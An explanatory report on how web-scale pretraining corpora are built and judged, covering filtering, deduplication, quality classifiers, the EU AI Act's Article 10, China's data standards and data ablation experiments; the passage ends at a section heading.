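# Data quality standards for web-scale pretraining corpora

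## How a pretraining corpus is made

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a large language model first learns to predict language. Engineers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Held reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026) that recent models with downloadable weights have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Most of that text began as public web pages, which a curation pipeline turns into training text through a sequence of automatic steps. Most decisions about corpus quality are decisions about how to configure those steps.

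The training task itself is simple. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text then supplies the token that did come next. For a corpus of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, training adjusts the model to lower the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which falls as the model puts more probability on the tokens that really followed.

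This procedure needs no labels, because the right answer at each position is whatever the writer of the page typed next. If a page claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Sydney" is the right answer for training purposes, and the loss goes down as the model learns to expect it. By contrast, in a collection of X-rays for training a diagnostic system, a doctor has labeled each image "fracture" or "no fracture", and a second doctor can check the label against the image. Web text has no such labels to audit, so anyone looking for errors in a corpus has to check each claim against the facts.

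The Marin project, which develops language models in the open with non-profit funding, published a detailed account of one corpus in September 2026. Held gives the starting point as 152 open datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. That is roughly a hundred times the 242 billion tokens in *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025), a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library. A few large suppliers, among them the chip maker NVIDIA and the research institute AI2, had already extracted most of Marin's text from web archives and filtered it. Those early steps are easier to follow in the work of teams that started from raw pages.

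### From web page to plain text

Crawling determines which pages a corpus can contain. Most open corpora rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived part of the public web since 2007. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts the archive at about 10 petabytes and says the largest AI companies seem to have switched to their own crawlers. The newest release holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 768 million of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. The crawler cuts off content beyond 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so some long documents reach every later step without their endings.

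A raw web page surrounds its main text with code, menus and legal notices, so an extraction program has to pick out that text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made plain-text version, but many teams go back to the raw page because the ready-made text contains leftover menus and boilerplate, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model. *FLUX* (2026) reports that choosing an extractor involves a tradeoff between the amount of text kept, its cleanliness and the computation required. In its comparison, one pipeline had a measurable lead over another right after extraction but lost most of it after aggressive filtering.

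The next step is language identification. A small classifier, very often fastText, gives each document a language label and a confidence score, and an engineer picks the cutoff. For a Hindi corpus, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) set the cutoff at 0.69 for the first of two classifiers. *CORTEX* (2026) uses three passes: a fast filter for obviously foreign pages, then fastText, then a quality score that marks down text in the wrong language.

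In many pipelines, rule-based filters account for most of the discarded documents. These filters are lists of blocked web addresses and simple tests of form, such as whether a document is too short, repeats itself, or has too low a proportion of letters. People write the rules and set the thresholds, and a program applies them to documents nobody has looked at. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, the rules cut 1.65 billion documents to 731 million, a 56 percent reduction. Some teams add a safety step around this point. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier for sensitive content, and the Turkish pipeline masks personal information.

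Findings differ on how much good text the rules throw away. For its Nemotron-CC corpus, NVIDIA switched the rules off for documents that a quality classifier had rated highly, and reports more usable text with no loss of accuracy in the trained model. The Portuguese team tried a similar exemption, kept only 0.4 percent more documents, and went back to the plain rules. The two teams used different classifiers and worked in different languages, so both results may well be right, but a threshold that works on one collection needs to be tested again on the next.

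### Duplicates

The web contains a lot of duplicate text, and an archive that revisits the same pages for years contains even more. Deduplication removes the extra copies, so that any repetition left in training is deliberate. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes deduplicating 99 Common Crawl snapshots together with some curated sources.

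The K2 team began with 48.83 billion documents that had already passed the filters. They first removed exact duplicates using a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which documents have already been processed and occasionally flags a new document as a repeat. This left 40.21 billion documents. The team set the error rate at one in a thousand, which on 40 billion documents would mean about 40 million wrongly removed.

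Near-duplicates are harder, because comparing every document with every other would take far too long. The usual method is MinHash. A program breaks each document into short overlapping runs and computes a signature, a list of numbers with a convenient property: the chance that two documents agree at any one position equals their overlap $s$, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. The Turkish pipeline arranges its signature in 14 groups of 8 numbers, and the usual rule in such a scheme is to flag a pair when at least one whole group matches. The chance of that is

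$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}.$$

The method catches practically every pair at 90 percent overlap, about 92 in 100 at 80 percent, 56 in 100 at 70 percent, and only about 5 in 100 at 50 percent. No sharp line separates a duplicate from a document that merely resembles another, so the engineer chooses the range of overlap over which the catch rate rises.

Deduplication also requires choosing which copy to keep. The K2 team preferred curated sources to Common Crawl and newer versions to older ones. Small clusters of near-duplicates were typically versions of one page that had changed over the years, such as a staff list, while clusters of a thousand or more were mostly templates like disclaimers and terms of service. After all these steps, the web portion of the corpus contained about 6.4 billion documents and 3.5 trillion words.

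Marin ran its own deduplication across all 152 datasets at once, which removed 2.33 billion documents (one in eight) containing 2.13 trillion tokens (about 8 percent of the text). NVIDIA, for example, had already deduplicated its corpus before Marin downloaded it. Much of the remaining overlap presumably exists because different suppliers processed the same Common Crawl pages.

### Quality scores and benchmark text

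Rules catch badly formed pages but do little about fluent text that is useless, so most teams now train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. The K2 team combined such a model with a second score for layout, based on features such as headings, tables and link density, and kept about 22 percent of its web documents as a premium subset. Documents in that subset average about 1,200 words, against 544 in the full web portion, and the team attributes the extra length to a bias in the classifier. The Hindi project had a language model rate documents for educational value and toxicity, but like the other scores described here, these ratings don't test whether a document is true.

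Much depends on how a good document is defined, and *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) shows this most clearly. It replaces both the extractor and the filters with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data. From the same fixed pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as the pipeline behind DCLM, an earlier open corpus, and 1.3 times as many as NVIDIA's. A full-sized language model is too expensive to run over the whole web, so Liang trained a chain of much smaller models to imitate it. Their decisions to keep or discard match the original's 94.6 percent of the time, and they produced a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

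Another step removes benchmark text, meaning the questions and answers of the public tests that developers later use to grade the model. A model that has trained on the answers can score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The standard method is literal matching, which misses reworded questions. Marin's program deletes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the starting corpus.

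About 23.1 trillion tokens remained. Marin then sorted the documents by topic and quality so that it could sample some groups more heavily than others. An embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents lie close together, placed each one in one of 40 topics without using hand-labelled examples. A separate scorer placed each document in one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. This produced 200 groups averaging 116 billion tokens each. Held thinks lower-quality documents are still useful, since much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

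The last step, mixing, sets how often each kind of document appears in training. K2's engineers repeated a document more often if the web had held many copies of it, reasoning that pages that persist for years tend to be worth keeping. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draws on 194 sources with over 15 trillion tokens, more than its training budget could use, and it uses only part of some sources and repeats others. Marin chose its proportions with about a thousand proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict how a mixture will affect a large model.

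### Why nobody reads the corpus

Marin's starting corpus is too large for people to read in a practical amount of time. It contains about 19 trillion words, assuming three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English. One person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 150,000 years, and ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would need about 66 years. Even spending only one minute on each document, the same person would need about 35,600 years.

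Only automatic checks cover the whole corpus, and careful reading is limited to samples. The K2 team, for example, used a language model to write questions and answers about hundreds of millions of its web documents. It then drew 8,000 documents at random and had another language model judge whether the passage supported each pair. The average score was above 95 percent, and people then looked over some of the pairs. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of an average but is nearly useless for finding rare defects. If one document in a million had some serious defect, Marin's starting corpus would contain about 18,700 of them, and a random sample of 8,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any.

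### What comes after pretraining

Many developers treat the late phase of pretraining as a separate stage called midtraining. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more selective set of text. Marin's model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). Late in the run, the team changed the data mixture and increased the amount of text the model could process at once from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. K2's midtraining followed about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining. It added long documents and examples of step-by-step reasoning, and used a larger share of machine-written text.

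Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the sequence for Snowball, a smaller Marin model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. It included supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; reinforcement learning, where it earns a reward for results that a program can verify; and a form of preference training, which favours better outputs over worse ones. Hall notes that post-training uses tasks, whereas pretraining uses documents. Developers build the tasks deliberately and can inspect many of them. The documents are far more numerous, and how much of their influence survives post-training is disputed.

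*Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no consensus definition of "quality". Some studies count diversity as part of it and others treat diversity separately, though nearly all associate quality with correctness or cleanness. The pipeline does a good deal to clean the text, but it doesn't directly test whether the text is correct.

Such a corpus can reasonably be held to several standards of quality. One, which now appears in law, is that the content should be accurate and should represent the people and settings that the model will affect. Model builders mostly judge a corpus by how good a model it produces. Advocates of provenance ask for a record of each part's source, date, licence and processing history. The narrowest standard controls only the data that carries a particular hazard or value and leaves most of the corpus alone.

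## Requiring accurate and representative data by law

The argument for a legal standard on content is that the people harmed by a model's errors often can't protect themselves. Suppose an employer ranks job applications with an AI system that learned from text in which people with one applicant's background rarely hold senior jobs. The applicant can't see the training data or choose a different system, and may never find out that the ranking was unfair. The employer usually can't see the data either. Only the developer can check it, and the developer bears little of the harm from its mistakes. For much the same reason, food law makes producers responsible for preventing salmonella, which shoppers can't test for.

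Testing the finished system catches some errors, but testers mostly find the kinds of errors they look for. If a system works badly for a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants, its average score barely changes. Some errors also reinforce themselves. When a system sends more police to one district, more crime is recorded there, and those records enter the next training set. These are reasons to examine the data as well as the finished system.

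Quality rules have also worked on datasets of ordinary size. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the European standards body ETSI has published 18 metrics of data quality, and that tests on real datasets revealed privacy risks and gender bias. In a hospital's table of patients, a program can count the empty fields, and a statistician can compare the share of women in the table with the share among all the hospital's patients. The EU's AI law includes rules of this kind, but they are harder to apply to trillions of words of unlabelled web text.

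### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems. These are either safety components in products that already need an outside safety assessment, or systems for uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, law enforcement and employment. The current wording, consolidated on 27 July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, sets requirements for both procedures and data.

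Paragraph 2 requires developers to have suitable procedures for collecting data and recording their origin, labelling and cleaning them, stating what they should measure, and judging whether there are enough of them. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. In principle, a developer could do all of this for a web corpus.

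Paragraph 3 sets the standard for content. The data that a developer uses to train, tune and test a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ...", all "in view of the intended purpose". On the natural reading, "to the best extent possible" qualifies only the requirements that data be free of errors and complete, so a developer can't excuse irrelevant data by saying that relevant data were hard to find.

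The Act does not define how to measure what is possible. A developer who never had anyone check the labels on a set of X-rays would struggle to justify it. A web corpus cannot be checked by hand, so a developer could argue that the usual filters are the best anyone can do. That argument may weaken over time. Liang's pipeline runs small language models over a very large pool of web pages to judge their usefulness, and a developer could try something similar to flag false claims. If such a check became cheap and reliable, leaving it out would be hard to defend.

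Article 10's reference to purpose causes a different problem, since a pretraining corpus has no single intended purpose. A page of false health rumours is a defect in training data for a medical adviser but a useful example for a system that detects misinformation. Representativeness also depends on use, because paragraph 3 refers to the people on whom the system will be used and paragraph 4 to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A corpus dominated by American English might suit a system used in Ohio but not one used in Lisbon. An assessor therefore has to choose an application before grading a corpus under Article 10.

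Paragraph 3 allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria even if no single dataset does, which could matter a lot for language models. A corpus with little Portuguese becomes more representative when the developer adds Portuguese text, but adding correct documents doesn't remove the false ones. A billion carefully checked tokens would also do little to improve the overall accuracy of a corpus of 20 trillion, since they would make up only 0.005 percent of the total. Article 10 doesn't specify how to weigh the parts. The combination looks much better if the assessor weighs data by their influence on the finished system, because a fine-tuning example can have far more influence per token than a web page.

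### How the wording softened

The Commission's April 2021 proposal was much stricter. Under it, datasets "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without the present qualifications. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (Liza, 2022) collected the early criticism. Fiazza had written that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill", and pointed to medical robotics, where a complete dataset would have to cover rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Ebers and colleagues thought the rule could not be enforced in practice and worried that it might hamper innovation.

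Liza also objected that it isn't clear what "error" means when a model learns from data without human labels, as in pretraining. A web page can be wrong in many more ways than a label can. It may have been accurate in 2015 but be out of date now, or it may quote a false rumour in order to refute it. The many untrue statements in a novel aren't errors in the relevant sense.

Liza also argued that completeness is impossible to evaluate, because no theory predicts how much data a deep neural network needs. But the article requires developers to assess the quantity of data, and they can do so without such a theory by measuring how performance changes as they add more.

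The final law added "sufficiently", "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose", and it no longer requires the assessment of quantity to be "prior". It is stricter in one respect, because developers must now act against the biases they find, while the proposal only required them to look. The softer wording largely resolves Fiazza's objection, since nobody has to show that a dataset is perfect. Liza's objection about errors still applies, because a developer who must remove errors as far as possible needs to know what counts as an error.

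The Commission's summary of Article 10 has no legal force. It leaves out the qualifications and describes the required data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A company that relied on the summary would prepare for something close to the 2021 rule.

### High-risk systems that use general-purpose models

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data quality criteria for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models as such. The Act covers those models in a separate chapter, which requires developers to publish a summary of training content, among other things, but does not require the data to be accurate or representative. A developer can therefore release a large language model in the EU without showing that its corpus meets the Article 10 criteria.

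A small firm that fine-tunes an open model to screen CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and its fine-tuning examples and test cases clearly have to meet the Act's data quality criteria. It is less clear whether the pretraining corpus must meet them too. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and pretraining fits nearly all of them, so a literal reading includes the corpus. But the firm didn't choose that corpus and probably can't obtain it. A more practical reading would limit the duty to data that the firm selected itself.

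Article 53 of the Act requires the model's developer to supply documentation to companies that build on the model, including the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated. The firm might learn from this that the corpus contains little Portuguese, but it couldn't estimate how many of the Portuguese pages are wrong.

Under paragraph 6, the criteria apply only to the testing data if development doesn't use techniques that involve training a model. A firm that only writes instructions for a ready-made model could also try to rely on this rule, but it's unclear whether it can when someone else trained the model. If it can, the content standard applies only to the test set, which is small and labelled, and where words like "error" and "complete" have a fairly definite meaning.

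No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties aren't yet in force. A Council of the EU timeline had scheduled the high-risk rules to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment barely changed the content standard. In Article 10, it deleted paragraph 5, which had let developers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and inserted references to a new Article 4a.

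### The European and international standards

The Act leaves measurement to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities then start by assuming that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

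The standard for datasets has the provisional number prEN 18284. According to the *Artificial Intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, it covers any data for any AI technology, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Work began in September 2024. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft had separate parts for raw data and for annotations. Another part, on using datasets, stressed the independence of test data. For poisoned data, the draft referred developers to the cybersecurity standard.

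Davenport's slides also show how hard the drafting was. The group decided not to standardise the old paragraph 5, partly because it had no good way to define phrases like "strictly necessary" precisely. The group can't leave out "to the best extent possible", which is similarly hard to define. Davenport asked for help with measures of bias and more input on how to govern a dataset over its life.

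The AI standards were first due in April 2025, but a new request moved the deadline to August 2026. To save time, the two European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on any draft that does well in its public enquiry and to leave the comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The dataset draft hadn't reached that stage by February 2026, when ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gave 15 June as the target for sending it to the Commission. In July, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development. The companion standard on bias, prEN 18283, reached the working draft stage in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

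The only AI standard known to have reached the Official Journal by October 2026 is EN 18286, which covers how a company organises and documents its work (quality management) rather than datasets. Its enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). The process took about a year from the launch of the enquiry. At that pace, a dataset standard that entered enquiry at the end of 2026 would be cited around the time the first high-risk duties begin.

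People outside the committees can't easily follow their work. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, notes that confidentiality rules cover every draft. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The secrecy is awkward because the main justification for the standard is that the people affected can't inspect the data.

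An international series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, is already available. Part 2 contains a data quality model and a set of measures (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024)). Part 3 covers management and "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024)). Part 4 describes a process for organisations of any size, including how to label data for supervised learning (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024)). All three had entered the procedure for adoption as European standards by late 2024. A Chinese standards official announced on 24 November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted Part 4, whose drafting China led, according to 新京报's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026), an article in a Beijing newspaper. An adopted standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

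The series is general, and none of these scopes addresses the particular features of web text. A more relevant project, on developing and maintaining corpora for language systems, started only in April 2026 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as ISO/IEC TS 26320).

### China's numerical limits

In April 2025, China issued two national standards that apply directly to pretraining data and include numerical criteria. Both took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. GB/T 45652-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology — Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the training data in more detail. The "T" marks a recommended standard,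 but GB/T 45654 supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it.

The main limit is that no more than 5 percent of a source's content may be "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. A developer must check a random sample of each source before collecting from it, and may not collect from a source that exceeds the limit. The developer must check again after collection, and may not train on data from a source that exceeds the same limit. Neither standard sets the size of these samples. An assessor reviews at least 10 percent of the developer's records of the checks.

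The developer then has to filter all the data and pass two further tests. In the first, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of risky content. In the second, keyword lists or classifiers examine at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be free of risky content. GB/T 45654 gives these figures in an appendix of reference methods, while GB/T 45652 puts them in its main text.

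The manual test is feasible. Documents in Marin's starting corpus average about 1,000 words, so one person reading 240 words a minute could read 4,000 of them in about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Like K2's sample of 8,000, a sample this size would probably miss rare defects. The permitted remainder would also be large, since four percent of Marin's 18.7 billion documents is about 750 million. The automatic test uses keywords and classifiers, which the standards also recommend for filtering. A developer who uses the same classifier for both will mostly confirm that the filter ran.

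Some of the rules fit web data badly. GB/T 45652 requires at least two sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of that type, so a type can have at most 100 sources. If every website counts as a source, no ordinary web corpus could comply, because a single Common Crawl release covers 41.2 million hosts. The rule makes sense only if a developer treats a large collection as one source. The 5 percent limit then applies to the collection's average, so a collection can pass even if some of its sites are very bad.

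The defects covered by the Chinese rules differ considerably from what Article 10 seems to mean by errors. GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, and the 5 percent limit mainly concerns the first 29. Eight of those 29 are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and "false and harmful information". Nine more are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation.

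The phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" comes from China's rules for online content. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the predecessor of GB/T 45654, defined it as 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types listed in those rules. A table in Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that they range from opposing the basic principles of the constitution to using exaggerated titles. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

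GB/T 45654 lists plain inaccuracy as its thirtieth risk, outside the 29 that count toward the 5 percent threshold. It defines inaccuracy as content grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and lists it for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. A page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia therefore wouldn't normally count toward the 5 percent. GB/T 45652 requires developers to assess the authenticity of pretraining data but sets no threshold, and it specifies checks for wrong knowledge only for fine-tuning data. China's numerical requirements therefore apply mostly to forbidden content, and the EU's accuracy requirement has no numerical threshold.

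The Chinese rules can also make a corpus less representative. If a developer removes criticism of the government, the corpus no longer reflects what people write about the government. Both standards also require a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data alongside foreign data, again without a figure. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these rules. CSET, in the introduction to its translation of the final Standardization Administration of China text, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

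## Judging data by the model it produces

Most people who build pretraining corpora use a standard that mentions neither accuracy nor forbidden content. They train a model on the data and see how well it performs. If it outscores an otherwise identical model trained on a second corpus, the first corpus is better, whatever a careful reader would think of the two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, give a formal version. The best of several candidate datasets $D_1,\dots,D_n$ is

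$$D^{*}=\underset{D_i}{\arg\min}\;\min_{\lambda}\;\ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D_i;\lambda)\big),$$

where $\theta(D_i;\lambda)$ is the model that results from training on $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on text held back from training. Many builders use benchmark scores instead of the loss. Either way, the definition doesn't refer to what the documents say.

This approach has produced large gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public corpora, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest corpora let a model reach a given score with 12.0 times less computation than the 2019 corpus did, while better model designs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han used ten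 fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, so their result assumes that benchmark scores are what matters. They also think the gains from data may be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text.

### Data ablations

Builders call this kind of controlled comparison a data ablation. Two projects from 2024 made it the usual method for open corpora. One was FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tested each step of the pipeline by training models with 1.71 billion parameters. Within an experiment, the models had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, and only the version of the data differed. To reduce the effect of chance, the team trained two models for each version, with different random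 samples of the data and different random initial weights, and averaged their scores. Most tests of filters used about 28 billion tokens per model, and some later runs used 350 billion. In total, the team trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 GPU hours.

The team chose eight benchmarks because their scores varied little between models trained on different samples of the same data, rose more or less steadily during training, and were better than random guessing at this model size. They include HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

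The experiments sometimes contradicted the team's expectations. The team had assumed that removing duplicates across all snapshots at once would raise scores, but it barely did. In another case, models trained on an older corpus, C4, did better on HellaSwag, so the team tested C4's filters. Dropping every line without closing punctuation gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed about 30 percent of the tokens. The remaining C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7 percent.

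One of those remaining rules deletes any document that contains a curly bracket. It gave a small gain and removed 2.8 percent of the tokens. Curly brackets are rare in prose but common in program code, and none of the eight benchmarks tests programming, so the experiment couldn't have detected harm to a model's ability to code. Builders usually add code from separate sources, which limits any such harm.

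The other project, DataComp-LM or DCLM, turned data ablation into a competition. Its organisers supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training code and 53 tests. Entrants could filter the pool or mix in their own data, and the dataset that produced the best model won. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, contained about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline answered 64 percent of the MMLU questions correctly.

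### Newer corpora

Several corpora have since beaten both. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from each of several corpora and averaged their scores on 18 benchmarks. The average was 44.13 for their own corpus, Darwin-CC, 42.42 for DCLM, and 36.52 for FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as highly educational.

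Language models wrote the cleaning instructions used to make Darwin-CC, which covered eight categories of academic web text, and improved them over 30 rounds. In each round, one model applied the current instructions to 500 documents and another graded a sample of the results from 1 to 10. The team used these grades because training a model to test each set of instructions would have taken thousands of GPU hours. So even builders who agree that data should be judged by the model it produces often have to use a substitute during development, and train a model only to check the final dataset.

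A few benchmarks can also account for much of an average gain. Compared with the uncleaned text, Darwin-CC gained 3.96 points on average across the 18 benchmarks, but 18.64 on MMLU and 13.48 on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. These two account for about 45 percent of the total gain. Darwin-CC consists entirely of academic text, about a third of it medical, so a different choice of 18 benchmarks could easily have changed which corpus scored highest.

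Liang instead compared corpora by bits per byte, a form of the loss that measures how efficiently a model predicts text. Models trained on pages that a language model had selected and cleaned did up to 12.9 percent better than models trained on DCLM or NVIDIA's corpus. Builders have also looked for better source text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* contains more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, all from PDF files, which open corpora had largely ignored and which include many long documents.

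### How a quality classifier gets its taste

DCLM-Baseline owed much of its success to a quality classifier. To train one, an engineer collects positive examples, meaning text of the kind the corpus should contain more of, and usually takes random web pages as negative examples. DCLM used fastText, the same fast program that many pipelines use to identify languages. In simplified form, it gives a document $d$ the score

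$$s(d)=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\Big).$$

Each $v_i$ is a list of numbers that represents one of the document's $n$ words or short phrases, $w$ is a list of weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $v$ and $w$ until positive examples score close to 1 and random pages close to 0. The engineer then scores the whole corpus and keeps the documents that score above some cutoff.

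The score therefore estimates how much a document resembles the positive examples. It can't test whether a page is true, because the formula averages over all the words. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a thousand-word page about Australia's capital would hardly change the score.

The choice of positive examples has varied a lot. According to Penedo and colleagues, the classifier for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on Wikipedia, books and WebText. WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval, so Reddit users' votes influenced which web pages the classifier rated highly. The RedPajama corpus used Wikipedia for its positive examples. DCLM used a set of instructions and answers made for training chatbots, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Unsurprisingly, a corpus selected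 this way helps a model answer questions.

More recently, builders have had a large language model grade a sample of pages and trained a small model to imitate the grades. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and used the labels to train a model with 300 million parameters, so the standards for quality come from GPT-4o and whoever wrote the labeling instructions. The smaller model gives nine scores, for writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, but none for factual accuracy.

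*CuraWeb* argues that relying on a single quality score makes a corpus less diverse and pushes out specialised knowledge. It therefore samples documents for both quality and variety, and reports an average gain of 1.8 percent over strong earlier corpora, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Relying on a single score can also exclude people whose writing doesn't resemble an encyclopedia or a tutorial.

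There is a theoretical reason why taste matters so much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish between data selection that helps a model learn faster and selection that improves the best result it can reach. If the goal is to predict text like that in the uncurated corpus, good selection can get the model to its best result sooner but cannot improve that result. Selection can improve it only when the target text differs from the uncurated corpus. Builders who want a model to be better than the average web page at something therefore have to decide what that is, and their choice of target text limits what curation can achieve.

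### Marin's proxy runs

Experiments can also settle the mixing step, as Held describes for Marin. A mixture of the team's 200 topic and quality groups is a list of 200 weights, $w_1,\dots,w_{200}$, which can't be negative and add up to 1. Each weight is the share of training tokens that comes from one group. The method has four steps:

1. Choose many different mixtures.
2. Train a small model on each one and test it on benchmarks. Marin did just over 1,000 of these proxy runs.
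3. Fit a regression, a formula $\hat f(w_1,\dots,w_{200})$ that predicts the benchmark score from the weights.
4. Use the formula to look for a mixture with a high predicted score, and base the large run on it.

The regression saves a lot of computation, because predicting a new mixture's score takes almost no time, while testing the mixture takes another training run. Ai2 reports that the mixture from its version of the method was 12 percent better on downstream tasks than no mixing, and 3 times as data-efficient.

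The regression has to allow for diminishing returns and for groups that work well together. In a simple weighted sum, each group adds a fixed amount per unit of weight, so the highest predicted score would come from giving all the weight to the single best group, such as the top band of mathematics. But 200 groups form 19,900 pairs, and a thousand runs are too few to measure how every pair interacts, so the team has to assume that most interactions are small or follow a simple pattern.

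Small proxy runs can also fail to show the harm from repeating data. With a weight of 2 percent, a group of average size (116 billion tokens) would supply 360 billion tokens to a run of 18 trillion, so the model would train on each document about three times. A small proxy run with the same weights wouldn't get through the group even once, unless the team shrank the groups in proportion.

### Do rankings from small runs hold for large models?

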